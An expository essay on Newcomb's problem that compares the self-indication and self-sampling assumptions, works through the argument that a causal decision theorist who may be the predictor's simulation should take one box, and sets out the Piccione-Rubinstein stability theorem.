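# Which Anthropic Principle Leads a Causal Reasoner to Cooperate with a Predictor

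## Newcomb's problem and beliefs about which copy you are

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A predictor has already forecast what an agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Followers of CDT tend to end up with less money than other people, because they treat the forecast as a past event that their choice cannot affect. Since the mid-2000s, several writers have suggested a way for CDT to avoid this result. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, then an agent who cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation may be causing the forecast by choosing. How much this matters depends on the probability the agent should assign to being the simulation. Estimating that probability is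 a problem in anthropic reasoning, the part of probability theory that deals with evidence about one's own existence and place in the world. Its two best-known principles, the self-indication assumption and the self-sampling assumption, often give different answers.

### Two boxes and three recommendations

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and philosophers have argued about it in print since 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds T = $1,000, and an opaque one holds either a prize, M = $1,000,000, or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined you. It put the prize in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left the box empty if it expected you to two-box. Nobody can change the contents now. You know these rules and have good evidence that the predictor is usually right. One-boxing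 is the cooperative act because the predictor rewards it.

Suppose that the predictor simulates nobody and is right with probability R whichever choice you make. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, counting the act itself as evidence. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates these values in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If you one-box, the prize is there with probability R, so you can expect RM. If you two-box, the prize is there only if the predictor has made a mistake, so you can expect T + (1 − R)M. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R exceeds 1/2 + T/(2M), which is 0.5005 at these stakes. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

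CDT recommends taking both boxes at every value of R. Let b be your probability, when you choose, that the opaque box contains the prize M. Your choice doesn't affect b, so one-boxing is worth bM and two-boxing is worth bM + T, which is $1,000 more for any b.

The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value when judged before the problem begins. Here it is to one-box. With an accurate predictor, people who plan to one-box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who plan to two-box usually leave with $1,000. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if the predictor read your choice off your DNA at birth, a causal reasoner who made plans at any later age would still plan to two-box, because neither the plan nor the choice could affect the prediction. They therefore value a plan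 evidentially, by conditioning on your having it, and one-boxing is the best advance plan in this sense.

So CDT alone recommends taking both boxes. Many philosophers agree with it, and so does Neal if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, such as what philosophy graduate students generally choose. But he thinks the same causal reasoning favors taking only one box if the predictor simulates your thoughts in detail, because you would not then know whether you were the person or the simulation.

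### Sleeping Beauty

This kind of uncertainty concerns self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines as a belief about who or where you are within the world, as opposed to a belief about what the world itself is like. In a standard example from the philosopher David Lewis, two gods know every fact about the world they share. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Someone who knows for certain that a predictor has run exactly one simulation is in much the same position. They know that there are two choosers and what each can bring about, but not which one they are.

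In the gods' case it seems natural to split your credence evenly. Assigning credences is harder when you are also unsure how many candidates there are. The standard puzzle about this is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) brought into the philosophical literature. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake you on Monday, give you a drug that erases your memory of that waking, and wake you again on Tuesday. You know all this in advance. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

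One answer is 1/2. Your credence started at 1/2 because the coin was fair. You always knew that you would wake at least once, so you learn nothing about the coin by waking, and your credence should stay at 1/2. People who accept this argument are called halfers.

The other answer is 1/3, and the quick argument for it appeals to frequencies. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads, so you should give heads a credence of 1/3 on each waking. Elga also offers an argument that does not rely on repetition. On waking, you might be in any of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because they would feel exactly alike and every fact about the world would be the same in either case. The two tails predicaments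 are therefore equally likely. Suppose the researchers wake you on Monday and toss the coin only afterwards, to decide whether to wake you again. This order should not change your credence on waking. If they then told you that it was Monday, you should give heads 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. Since all three predicaments are equally likely, your credence in heads on waking should be 1/3.

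Both positions have a difficulty. A halfer who divides the tails credence evenly assigns 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. On learning that it is Monday, this halfer has to rule out the Tuesday possibility and raise the credence in heads to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. The thirder has to explain why a credence in heads of 1/2 on Sunday should become 1/3 on Monday when waking has ruled out no possible world. Elga accepts this change and explains that your location in time is irrelevant to the coin on Sunday but relevant on Monday, because heads is possible if today is Monday and impossible if today is Tuesday. He concludes that a rational agent can change its mind without new information or a lapse in reasoning.

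Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for changing credences, does not settle what you should believe about which copy you are. Under this rule, once you learn a proposition, you remain certain of it permanently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this works for the atomic number of lead but fails for "it is not yet noon", which you may know now and must give up later. Philosophers widely agree that the rule needs some amendment for self-locating beliefs, but they disagree considerably about which.

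The dispute is still open. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), a paper on repeated betting in the problem, describes the debate as continuing and lists Lewis as the prominent early defender of 1/2. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga's 1/3, while *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 against what its conclusion calls the dominant position. That defence rests in part on the claim that CDT is unsuited to the problem, so it offers little support for combining halfing with CDT.

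### The two rules

The two answers generalise into rules that apply to any situation in which several observers might be you.

Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), from *Anthropic Bias* (2002), is the principle that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a certain set of observers in the actual world, called the reference class. To apply it, you take the prior probability of each possible world and divide it evenly among the members of the reference class in that world. A world therefore gets no extra weight for having more observers.

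The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by how many observers in it could be you, so a world with twice as many candidates gets twice the weight. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes it as treating your own existence as evidence about how many observers there are, and remarks that Sleeping Beauty arguably shows that one should accept it. Bostrom coined the name for only the extra weight on populous worlds, which one would then add to the self-sampling assumption (SSA). In the usage that is now common, which the wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* follows, the name covers the two together.

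An example from Bostrom illustrates both rules without any sleeping or forgetting. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it also creates a second room, whose occupant has a white beard. The rooms are dark, and you are in one of them. SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2. SIA gives it 1/3, because there are two people you could be on heads and only one on tails. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. Under SSA your credence in tails rises to 2/3, since you were certain to see a black beard on tails and had only an even chance of seeing one on heads. Under SIA it rises from 1/3 to 1/2. These match the updates that a halfer and a thirder, respectively, make on learning that it is Monday. Bostrom sided with SSA in the book and argued against SIA.

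SSA requires a reference class, and the choice of class can change its answer. Bostrom replaces the white-bearded man with a rock. Rocks are outside the class because you could never have found yourself being one, so learning that you are the black-bearded man is now no evidence about the coin, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. What you should believe about the toss therefore depends on whether the thing in the other room counts as an observer of the relevant kind. Bostrom's doubtful cases include chimpanzees, people who know nothing of the experiment, and superintelligent computers. With the narrowest class, which admits only observers whose evidence matches yours exactly, SSA becomes halfing.

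### Counting the predictor's simulations

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with probability p, the predictor runs n simulations of you and bases its prediction on what they do. Otherwise it runs none and fills the opaque box in a way that does not depend on you, such as by tossing a coin. Every simulation has the same evidence as the real person. Let q be your simulation credence, the probability you give to being one of the simulations.

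| What the predictor does | Probability | Real people choosing | Simulations choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates | p | 1 | n |
| Does not simulate | 1 − p | 1 | 0 |

For SIA, count expected numbers. Cooper and colleagues, who call the rule generalised thirding, define your credence in being at a given position as the expected number of times that position occurs, divided by the expected number for all positions together. The expected number of simulations is pn. There is one real person in either case, so the expected number of real people is p + (1 − p) = 1. The total is 1 + pn, and therefore

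q = pn/(1 + pn) under SIA.

For SSA, let the reference class be the real person and whatever simulations exist. The world in which the predictor simulates keeps its original probability p. It contains n + 1 members of the class, and n of them are simulations, so a random draw within that world picks a simulation with probability n/(n + 1). In the other world the draw can only pick the real person. Hence

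q = pn/(n + 1) under SSA.

If you know that the predictor simulates, so that p = 1, both formulas reduce to n/(n + 1). With one simulation, each rule gives a credence of 1/2 that you are simulated. With three, each gives 3/4, which matches Neal's treatment of a predictor that follows the majority of three simulations, where he puts your chance of being the real participant at 1/4. Both rules divide credence evenly among the copies within a single world, so they differ only when p is below 1 and the number of observers is uncertain. SIA then always gives the larger q, because it shifts credence towards the world with more copies. As n grows, q approaches 1 under SIA but cannot exceed p under SSA.

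A worked example from Cooper and colleagues provides a check. Their predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates you once and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The predictor is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. At the usual stakes, the best advance plan is still to one-box, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing. Here p = 1/2 and n = 1, so q is (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3 under SIA and (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4 under SSA.

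This problem has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. You might be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. A thirder assigns each possibility a probability of 1/3, while a halfer assigns them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

With a million dollars in play, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4 doesn't affect CDT's recommendation, since either is far more than CDT needs to recommend one-boxing. Neal mentions versions in which the prize is 100 or only 10 times the sure sum, perhaps because it is then easier to believe that the value of money rises in proportion to its amount. With a ratio of 3, CDT's recommendation can depend on whether we use SIA or SSA. Let M = $3,000, T = $1,000, p = 0.4 and n = 1. SIA gives q = 0.4/1.4 = 2/7, or about 0.29, while SSA gives q = 0.4 × 1/2 = 1/5, which is different enough to change the recommendation.

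The best advance plan in this low-stakes case is to one-box, though by a small margin. Planning to one-box secures the prize on the 40 per cent of occasions when the predictor simulates, which is worth $1,200 on average, but gives up the sure $1,000. The predictor's behaviour on the other occasions adds the same amount to either plan. If it fills the box half the time on those occasions, planning to one-box is worth $2,100 and planning to two-box is worth $1,900.

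These credences can affect a causal reasoner's choice only if a simulated agent has some reason to care what goes into the box. The simulation will never spend the money, and presumably it ceases to exist soon after choosing. Neal considers an agent who, if simulated, would not care what the real person receives. Such an agent should decide as if it were certainly real, because if it is simulated, its choice affects nothing it wants. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, as before. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it is not the real person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, arguing that a concern for "me" that excludes people who closely resemble me would also exclude my future self. An egoist could answer that my future self will inherit what I now think and do, while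 the real person inherits nothing from the simulation, so Neal's case that the indifference is incoherent is weaker than his case that it is bizarre.

Cooper and colleagues avoid the question by assigning utility to how the whole episode ends, so every copy ranks the outcomes the same way. From here on, we assume that a simulated agent cares about the real person's payout exactly as the real person does, unless otherwise stated.

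## The argument that you may be the predictor's simulation

Suppose that the predictor is almost never wrong. The argument that a causal reasoner should then take only the opaque box has four steps:

1. A predictor can reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating people's thoughts in detail.
2. A simulated person cannot tell that it is simulated, so you may be the simulation.
3. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.
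4. The prize is so large that even a small chance of causing the predictor to fill the box is worth more than $1,000. You should therefore take one box.

Several people found this argument independently. Neal wrote a paper on it in the 1980s, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected, and he published a short version in 2006. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already posted the same idea on his blog, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). He wanted to take the million without believing that the future affects the past. Neal's 2026 paper discusses the argument most fully.

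David Lewis, who invented the example of the two gods, had come close to this argument much earlier. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". He wrote that one could predict whether he will take his thousand by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it does. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described this method without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica. Lewis recommended taking the thousand however reliable the prediction. In his defence, he had defined the problem so that nothing you do now affects whether you get the million, and someone certain of that cannot be the replica. But he did not explain how anyone facing a perfect replica could be certain of it.

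### Why a near-perfect predictor would need a copy of you

The argument for the first step is that a choice can depend on anything in a person's mind. Aaronson imagines a chooser whose thoughts drift to a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar. The chooser counts the letters in the three names, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to know which memories were going to surface. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", borrowing from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if any method that solves it would also solve every other problem in the class. On this view, anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes you will open could predict anything else about you.

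Neal gives more ordinary examples, in which your choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back to you or your pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the person.

Readers of Aaronson's blog disputed this step. One, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory you liked. When another reader objected that people's mental powers are too limited for that, Aaronson narrowed his claim to say that the predictor must be able to predict your choice and anything that might affect it, and so must create a second instance of you at least for the moment of choosing.

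This version is more plausible, but it barely applies to people whose choices depend on little. For example, Wolfgang suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could check whether you knew and accepted it. The predictor would then be right about most such people without simulating them, and they would do better to take both boxes. So the first step is most convincing for a predictor that is almost always right about everybody, including people who waver until the last minute. In 2006, Neal argued that anyone who takes the paradox seriously should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation.

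Nobody knows whether such a simulation is possible. Classical physics would allow it in principle, because the predictor could measure every molecule as precisely as it liked and calculate what happens next. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, since nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. But thought may depend only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure. Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would often choose differently. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the simulation is nearly perfect. The quantum limit wouldn't matter if the participant were a program on a digital computer, but Neal sets that case aside because the standard problem is about people.

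Choosing at random does not necessarily defeat the predictor either. Suppose you take one box with probability x, and the predictor learns x and fills the opaque box with the same probability. Aaronson calculates your expected payoff as $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x), which is highest when x = 1. The predictor will sometimes guess wrong, but people who are more likely to take one box still do better on average, so the original puzzle remains.

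### Why you cannot tell, and what your choice would cause

The second step assumes that a good enough simulation of a person is conscious. Neal gets this from functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Aaronson gets it by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He writes that if you pinched yourself to prove that you were real, the simulation would do the same and be just as convinced. The predictor also has a reason to keep the simulation from knowing that it is one, because a simulation that knew could be a poor guide to what the real person does. It could take one box to get the money into the real box, and the real person, knowing that they were real, could then take both.

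If functionalism is false, the simulation may be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. You know you have experiences, so in that case you would know you were not the simulation. Neal thinks you should then treat the prediction like one based on statistics and take both boxes.

The third step sounds like backward causation, since the predictor has supposedly filled the box before you choose. A mathematics student who rediscovered the argument in an online forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, dealt with this by setting out the order of events:

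1. The predictor scans the real person and starts the simulation.
2. The simulated person is told that the boxes are ready, and chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real box, or leaves it empty, according to that choice.
4. The real person chooses.

The simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box and the real person chooses after, so neither choice affects the past. One reader objected that CDT stops being CDT once it allows a choice to influence the prediction. Neal replied in the comments that you can treat the real and simulated people as two people making two decisions. The only odd feature is that you don't know which of them you are, and milder ignorance of this kind is common. You might know from family lore that you are descended from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Neal's reply seems right, because CDT tells you to consider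 what your act would cause, and you can be unsure about that when you don't know which person you are.

Neal and Aaronson think of the two copies differently. In his later essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson describes them as separate in space and time but "tethered together" by common interests, and in his blog post he compares them to Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, two names for one man. Neal rejects the idea that they are one person who must always choose alike, partly because randomising can be the better choice when a predictor follows the majority of three simulations. Neal's version suits CDT better because it doesn't require you to control the other copy's choice.

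### How likely you must be to be the simulation

Assume that the predictor runs at most one simulation and follows its choice. If you are the simulation, taking one box instead of two causes the predictor to put the prize M in the real box. The real person then receives M more than they otherwise would, whether they take one box or two. If you are the real person, taking one box instead of two costs you the sure sum T, whatever the opaque box contains. With a simulation credence of q, CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

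qM − (1 − q)T.

CDT recommends one box when qM exceeds (1 − q)T, which is the same as q exceeding T/(M + T).

At the usual stakes this threshold is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. It rises as the prize shrinks relative to the sure sum, to about 0.01 when the prize is 100 times the sure sum and about 0.09 when it is 10 times. In the low-stakes case from the previous section, with M = $3,000 and T = $1,000, the threshold is 1/4. Since q was 2/7 under SIA and 1/5 under SSA, CDT favours one-boxing by about $143 with SIA and two-boxing by $200 with SSA. Only SIA leads CDT to the best advance plan in this case.

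Because the threshold is low at the usual stakes, the argument can succeed even if you doubt its first two steps, that the predictor simulates people and that a simulation would be conscious. Suppose you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that the predictor runs one conscious simulation of you. Then q is about 0.0099 under SIA and 0.005 under SSA. Both are well above the threshold of 0.001, so CDT still recommends taking one box.

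### One simulation worked out

Neal works through the case in which you know the predictor runs exactly one simulation. You have no evidence about which copy you are, so q = 1/2. The table shows what the real person receives, depending on what you do, which copy you are and what the other copy does.

| | You are real; the simulation takes one box | You are real; the simulation takes two | You are the simulation; the real person takes one box | You are the simulation; the real person takes two |
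|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

In the standard problem, CDT can recommend taking both boxes without using any probabilities, because doing so is better whatever the predictor has done. Here, taking both is better in the first two columns, where you are real, but taking one is better in the other two, where you are simulated. The gain is the same within each pair of columns, so CDT needs only the probability of being each copy. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this figure.

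EDT also needs the accuracy R, here the probability that the two copies choose alike. If you both take one box, the real person gets $1,000,000. If you both take two, the real person gets $1,000. If you choose differently, the real person gets either nothing or $1,001,000, depending on which copy took one box. You are equally likely to be either copy, so the average payoff when you differ is $500,500 whichever choice you make. These cases therefore cancel out, and the expected gain from taking one box is R × ($1,000,000 − $1,000), or $999,000 × R.

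With a near-perfect predictor, EDT's figure is almost twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT counts only what your own choice causes, while EDT also counts what your choice indicates about the other copy's. If each of the two copies contributes $499,500 by taking one box, the total is $999,000. EDT's figure includes nearly all of this when R is close to 1, because your taking one box is strong evidence that the other copy does the same. At R = 1/2, your choice is no evidence about the other copy's, so EDT's figure falls to $499,500, the same as CDT's.

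In his 2006 paper, Neal also uses the simulation argument to answer a well-known argument for two-boxing. Robert Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, they would want you to take both, so it seems that you should. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will tell you to take one box. This advice is reasonable if the friend might also be simulated, since they couldn't tell whether the boxes they saw were real.

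### Predictors that simulate nobody

The first step of the argument is about near-perfect prediction, but EDT and CDT already disagree once the accuracy passes 0.5005. Neal shows how a predictor could do much better than that without simulating anyone. It sorts people by facts such as their height, their birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then finds out how often the people in each group take one box. Asking them would be unreliable, because people often act differently when the money is real. The predictor would have to convince a sample of people that they were facing a genuine and accurate predictor, and watch what they did.

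In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a category, it correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Neal wants it to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. It can do this by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of people in the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each.

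An experiment suggests that such accuracy is achievable. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program, which was in fact fictitious, had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. They later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal thinks that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices. But the true accuracy could be much lower and still exceed 0.5005.

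EDT recommends taking one box only if your choice tells you something new about the prediction. If you know your category and what the predictor forecasts for it, you can work out the likely contents of the box before you choose. EDT and causal decision theory then both recommend taking both boxes. Neal shows that the two theories still disagree if you don't know your category, or if nothing you know distinguishes it from the others.

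Neal argues that you should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. He starts from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Most people agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case, because quitting would not remove the lesion. Similarly, in the category case, upbringing, education, genes and the like influence both your choice and the choices of the people the predictor studied, and taking one box would not change any of these influences.

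Neal also describes an intermediate case in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, based on what most people do. Each participant knows how large the majority is but not which choice it makes. Participants who see themselves as typical will treat their own choice as evidence of the majority's, so under EDT they should take one box. Yet either everyone finds the prize or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

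Neal argues that you should take both boxes if you know exactly which causes link your choice to the prediction, and that you should therefore also take both if you don't know. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, defends EDT by replying that these are different problems. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before you learn the causes, so the right choice afterwards doesn't determine the right choice before. Neal's best answer is his intermediate case, in which people who follow EDT reliably end up poorer than the two-boxers around them.

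The simulation argument therefore doesn't lead CDT to one-boxing in general. This fits Neal's view that CDT is right in both kinds of case. He argues that the intuitive appeal of one-boxing with a near-perfect predictor is no reason to prefer EDT, because CDT recommends one box there too. He suspects that when the predictor uses categories, people take one box because they are very unsure which causes link their choice to the prediction. But he sets aside people who only suspect that the predictor uses simulation, and at the usual stakes even a slight suspicion can change what CDT recommends. If the predictor is right 77 per cent of the time, and someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is running a conscious simulation of them, CDT recommends one box. Neal's advice to take both boxes is right for a causal reasoner only if they are almost certain that the predictor isn't simulating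 anyone.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, your choice is supposed to have no effect on the contents of the box, and Lewis made this part of his definition. Neal similarly requires that participants know the setup and that the predictor has filled the boxes before they start to deliberate. Someone who might be the simulation can't be sure the boxes are already filled, so a natural objection is that they face a different problem.

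Neal is willing to accept this objection. If it is right, he says, Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor is impossible, because only simulation could make the predictor so accurate. If it is wrong, the problem is possible and CDT recommends taking one box. Either way, nobody can use a near-perfect predictor to show that CDT leaves people poor. This is a good reply if near-perfect prediction requires simulation, but someone who rejects that premise can describe a near-perfect predictor that simulates nobody, and CDT will still recommend taking both boxes.

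The economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on Aaronson's post that we can explain the puzzle without a simulation. Just before the predictor collects its last information about you, you are better off being the sort of person who will take one box, but once you are choosing, you are better off taking both. He saw this as an ordinary case of wanting different things at different times. Aaronson replied that the problem is strange because the two moments are supposed to be identical. If you may be the simulation, you can't tell whether the predictor has finished learning about you.

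### Whether uncertainty about who you are can save CDT

A broader objection is that uncertainty about being the simulation helps CDT only in special cases and doesn't fix its main fault. For example, the argument doesn't work for the selfish agent of the previous section, who would not care about the real person's money if it were the simulation. If this agent has a credence of 1/2 that it is the simulation, CDT favours two-boxing by $500.

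Neal doubts that this kind of selfishness makes sense, but decision theory usually takes people's preferences as given. Aaronson assumes that the simulated you wants to maximise the real you's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and admits that it may be where the theory fails. Neal avoids the difficulty with an example in which you were planning to give the money to charity all along, so you want the charity to have it whichever copy you are. The objection is therefore correct about selfish agents, but it does not affect people whose goals don't depend on which copy they are.

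Selfish agents also face a problem that doesn't involve predictors. Imagine two exact copies of a selfish person in separate rooms. Each can either have $1,000,000 sent to the other or keep $1,000. Under CDT, both should keep the $1,000, because neither copy's choice can cause it to receive the million. Each ends up with $1,000, though each would have received $1,000,000 if both had chosen to send it. Being unsure which copy you are doesn't help, since the same reasoning applies to each. Critics of CDT think keeping the $1,000 is obviously a mistake when your exact copy is bound to do whatever you do.

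Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the replica, and he accepted that you should take the thousand however alike the two of you are. Neal gives the same advice to two embezzlers who merely resemble each other, but he would presumably question whether exact copies could be indifferent to each other. If they cared about each other's money as much as their own, under CDT each should send the million, even if they knew who they were. For selfish copies, a defender of CDT has to accept that both should keep the $1,000.

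Finally, some one-boxers say that their reason for taking one box has nothing to do with possibly being a simulation. Suppose that you practised many times with play money, and that the opaque box was full every time you took it alone and empty every time you took both. You would probably expect the same to happen with real money, without asking how the predictor did it. But in the practice rounds you could choose however you liked, for example by counting the letters in a friend's name. A predictor that relied on your genes or a category you belong to would soon make mistakes. If it made none, that would be good evidence that it was simulating you, and CDT would then also recommend taking one box, provided that you cared about the real person's winnings.

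## The case for self-indication

In the low-stakes case, where the prize is only three times the sure sum, CDT recommended the best advance plan with SIA and missed it with SSA. A little algebra shows why. On average, planning to one-box gains you pM − T over planning to two-box. With at most one simulation, SIA gives q = p/(1 + p), and CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

qM − (1 − q)T = (pM − T)/(1 + p).

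This is the plan's gain divided by 1 + p, the expected number of choosers. Since 1 + p is positive, the division doesn't change the sign, so CDT with SIA recommends one box exactly when one-boxing is the best plan. Under SSA, q is only p/2, and CDT recommends one box only if pM exceeds (2 − p)T. At these stakes, one-boxing is the best plan once p passes 1/3, but CDT with SSA recommends it only once p passes 1/2.

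The strongest reason for pairing CDT with SIA is a theorem that extends this agreement well beyond Newcomb's problem. A policy is stable (the usual term is "ratifiable") if CDT endorses it assuming that every other instance of you follows it. According to the theorem, the best advance plan is always stable under CDT with SIA if the problem depends on your policy only through exact copies of you. An exact copy here is anything that has your evidence and chooses with the same probabilities as you, including a simulation or yourself on a day you have forgotten.

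### Where the theorem comes from

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved the theorem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which is about people who forget what they once knew and doesn't mention predictors. The mathematics also applies to a predictor's simulations, because in both cases one policy governs several choices that you can't tell apart.

Piccione and Rubinstein described two ways to form beliefs at such a choice, which amount to SIA and to SSA with the narrowest reference class. They had no firm view about which was right, but they noticed that SSA exposes people to a losing series of bets. Their theorem holds only for SIA.

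Jessica Taylor reached the result again in 2016, for an agent that acts repeatedly but remembers nothing, so each choice can depend only on what it observes at the time. According to the online essay *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Taylor found that the optimal policies are a subset of the policies that CDT with SIA can follow. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer used Piccione and Rubinstein's proof to identify all the stable policies. As Cooper and colleagues restate their result, a policy is stable under CDT with SIA if and only if its value does not slope upward in the direction of any act.

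### The proof

Take a problem with one kind of choice and two acts, and suppose you take the first act with probability x every time the choice comes up. Let V(x) be the value of this plan, judged in advance. The choice may come up at several positions that you can't tell apart, such as being the real person and being the simulation. For each position i, define two quantities:

- fᵢ is the expected number of times you will be at that position if you follow the plan.
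- gᵢ is the causal gain there. It is how much more you would expect the whole episode to pay if you took the first act on that one visit instead of the second, and followed the plan everywhere else.

Now raise x by a tiny amount ε. At each visit, there is now a chance ε that you take the first act where you would otherwise have taken the second. The chance that this happens on two visits in the same episode is of the order of ε², which is negligible beside ε when ε is small enough. You can therefore add up the effects of changing one visit at a time, and the plan's value changes by about ε × Σfᵢgᵢ. In other words, the slope of the plan's value is

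V′(x) = Σfᵢgᵢ.

Next, bring in SIA. Let F be the expected number of visits to all the positions together. Your SIA credence in being at position i is fᵢ/F. CDT weights the causal gain at each position by your credence in being there, so it values the first act above the second by

Σ(fᵢ/F)gᵢ = V′(x)/F.

So CDT's comparison of the two acts always has the same sign as the slope of the plan's value.

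If the best plan has x strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, since otherwise a small change in x would improve the plan. Both acts then have equal value under CDT, so mixing them is permissible. If the best plan is x = 1, the slope there is zero or positive, so the first act is at least as good as the second under CDT. If it is x = 0, the slope is zero or negative, so the second act is at least as good as the first. Deviating gains nothing under CDT in any of the three cases, so the best plan is stable.

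Piccione and Rubinstein's proof uses algebra, which makes the counting of visits easier to see. The value of a plan is a sum over all the ways the episode could end, with each payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the acts that lead to it. If the first act has probability x and occurs d times on the way to some ending, that ending's term contains x to the power d. Differentiating with respect to x brings down d as a multiplier, so an ending counts once for every time the act occurs on the way to it. SIA counts the same way, because it gives a world more weight for every extra visit. SSA divides each world's weight among its visits, which removes the multiplier.

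The argument carries over to problems with more acts and more kinds of choice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that as an act becomes more probable at a given kind of choice, the plan's value rises at a rate equal to the expected number of visits to that kind of choice times the act's value under CDT with SIA. If the plan never leads to that kind of choice, the rate is zero, and their definition of stability doesn't restrict what you would do there.

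Very small changes to an advance plan also explain why a causal reasoner can agree with it. Changing the plan changes what every copy does, and normally only EDT accounts for all the copies at once. But when the change is very small, its effect on all the copies together is the sum of its effects on each, and CDT can count those.

### A box you can see into

*CDT=EDT=UDT* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $100. A perfect predictor simulates you looking at a large box that holds $1,000. If the simulated you takes only the large box, the predictor offers the real you the same full boxes. Otherwise, it offers you the boxes with the large one empty.

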